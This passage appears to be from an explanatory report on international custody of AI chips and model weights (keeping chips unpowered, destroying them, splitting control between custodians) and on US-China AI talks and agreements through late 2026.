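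Keeping the chips switched off would be much simpler. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a warehouse with 100,000 of them but only a one-megawatt supply could run about 1,400 at full power, and fewer once servers and cooling are counted. To use the rest, the custodian would have to move them or build a large new power connection, and inspectors could easily see either. However, the owners would lose the use of their chips.

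Destroying the chips would prevent anyone from seizing them later. The custodian would need to hold them only briefly, as the countries that handled Syria's chemicals did. But destroying them would also make any chips hidden elsewhere more valuable.

Governments could also divide control, with one custodian holding the chips and another holding the encrypted weights. Someone who seized the data centre would then have no model to run, and someone who stole the weights would have neither the key nor enough chips to serve many users. This works best for a model far ahead of all others, because someone who seized the chips could otherwise run a freely available model that was almost as good.

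### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no published agreement between governments called for handing AI chips or model weights to an outside custodian. The United States and China, which have the most to hand over, had agreed only to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no second round of talks followed. President Trump and President Xi revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026. The clearest official record is a statement by China's foreign ministry on 19 May, quoted by Fudan University, that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

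Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Trump said he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails". The Next Web reports that the summit produced no signed text on AI, no schedule and no working group. Keeping models away from criminals would require better security at each country's own companies, but neither country would have to give anything up.

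The next step came during Xi's visit to Washington in September. In almost identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The difference is that the American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

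In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that AI should not be allowed to take major military action on its own. This promise concerns how AI is used, so both countries can keep it without relinquishing any chips or models.

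American policy on chips is moving away from anything like shared custody. Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips in other countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers use, AsiaOne reports. At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

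A future custodian could build most easily on the incident channel in these agreements. If cameras failed at a joint data centre, for example, both governments would need to hear about it quickly from someone they trusted. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no details in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
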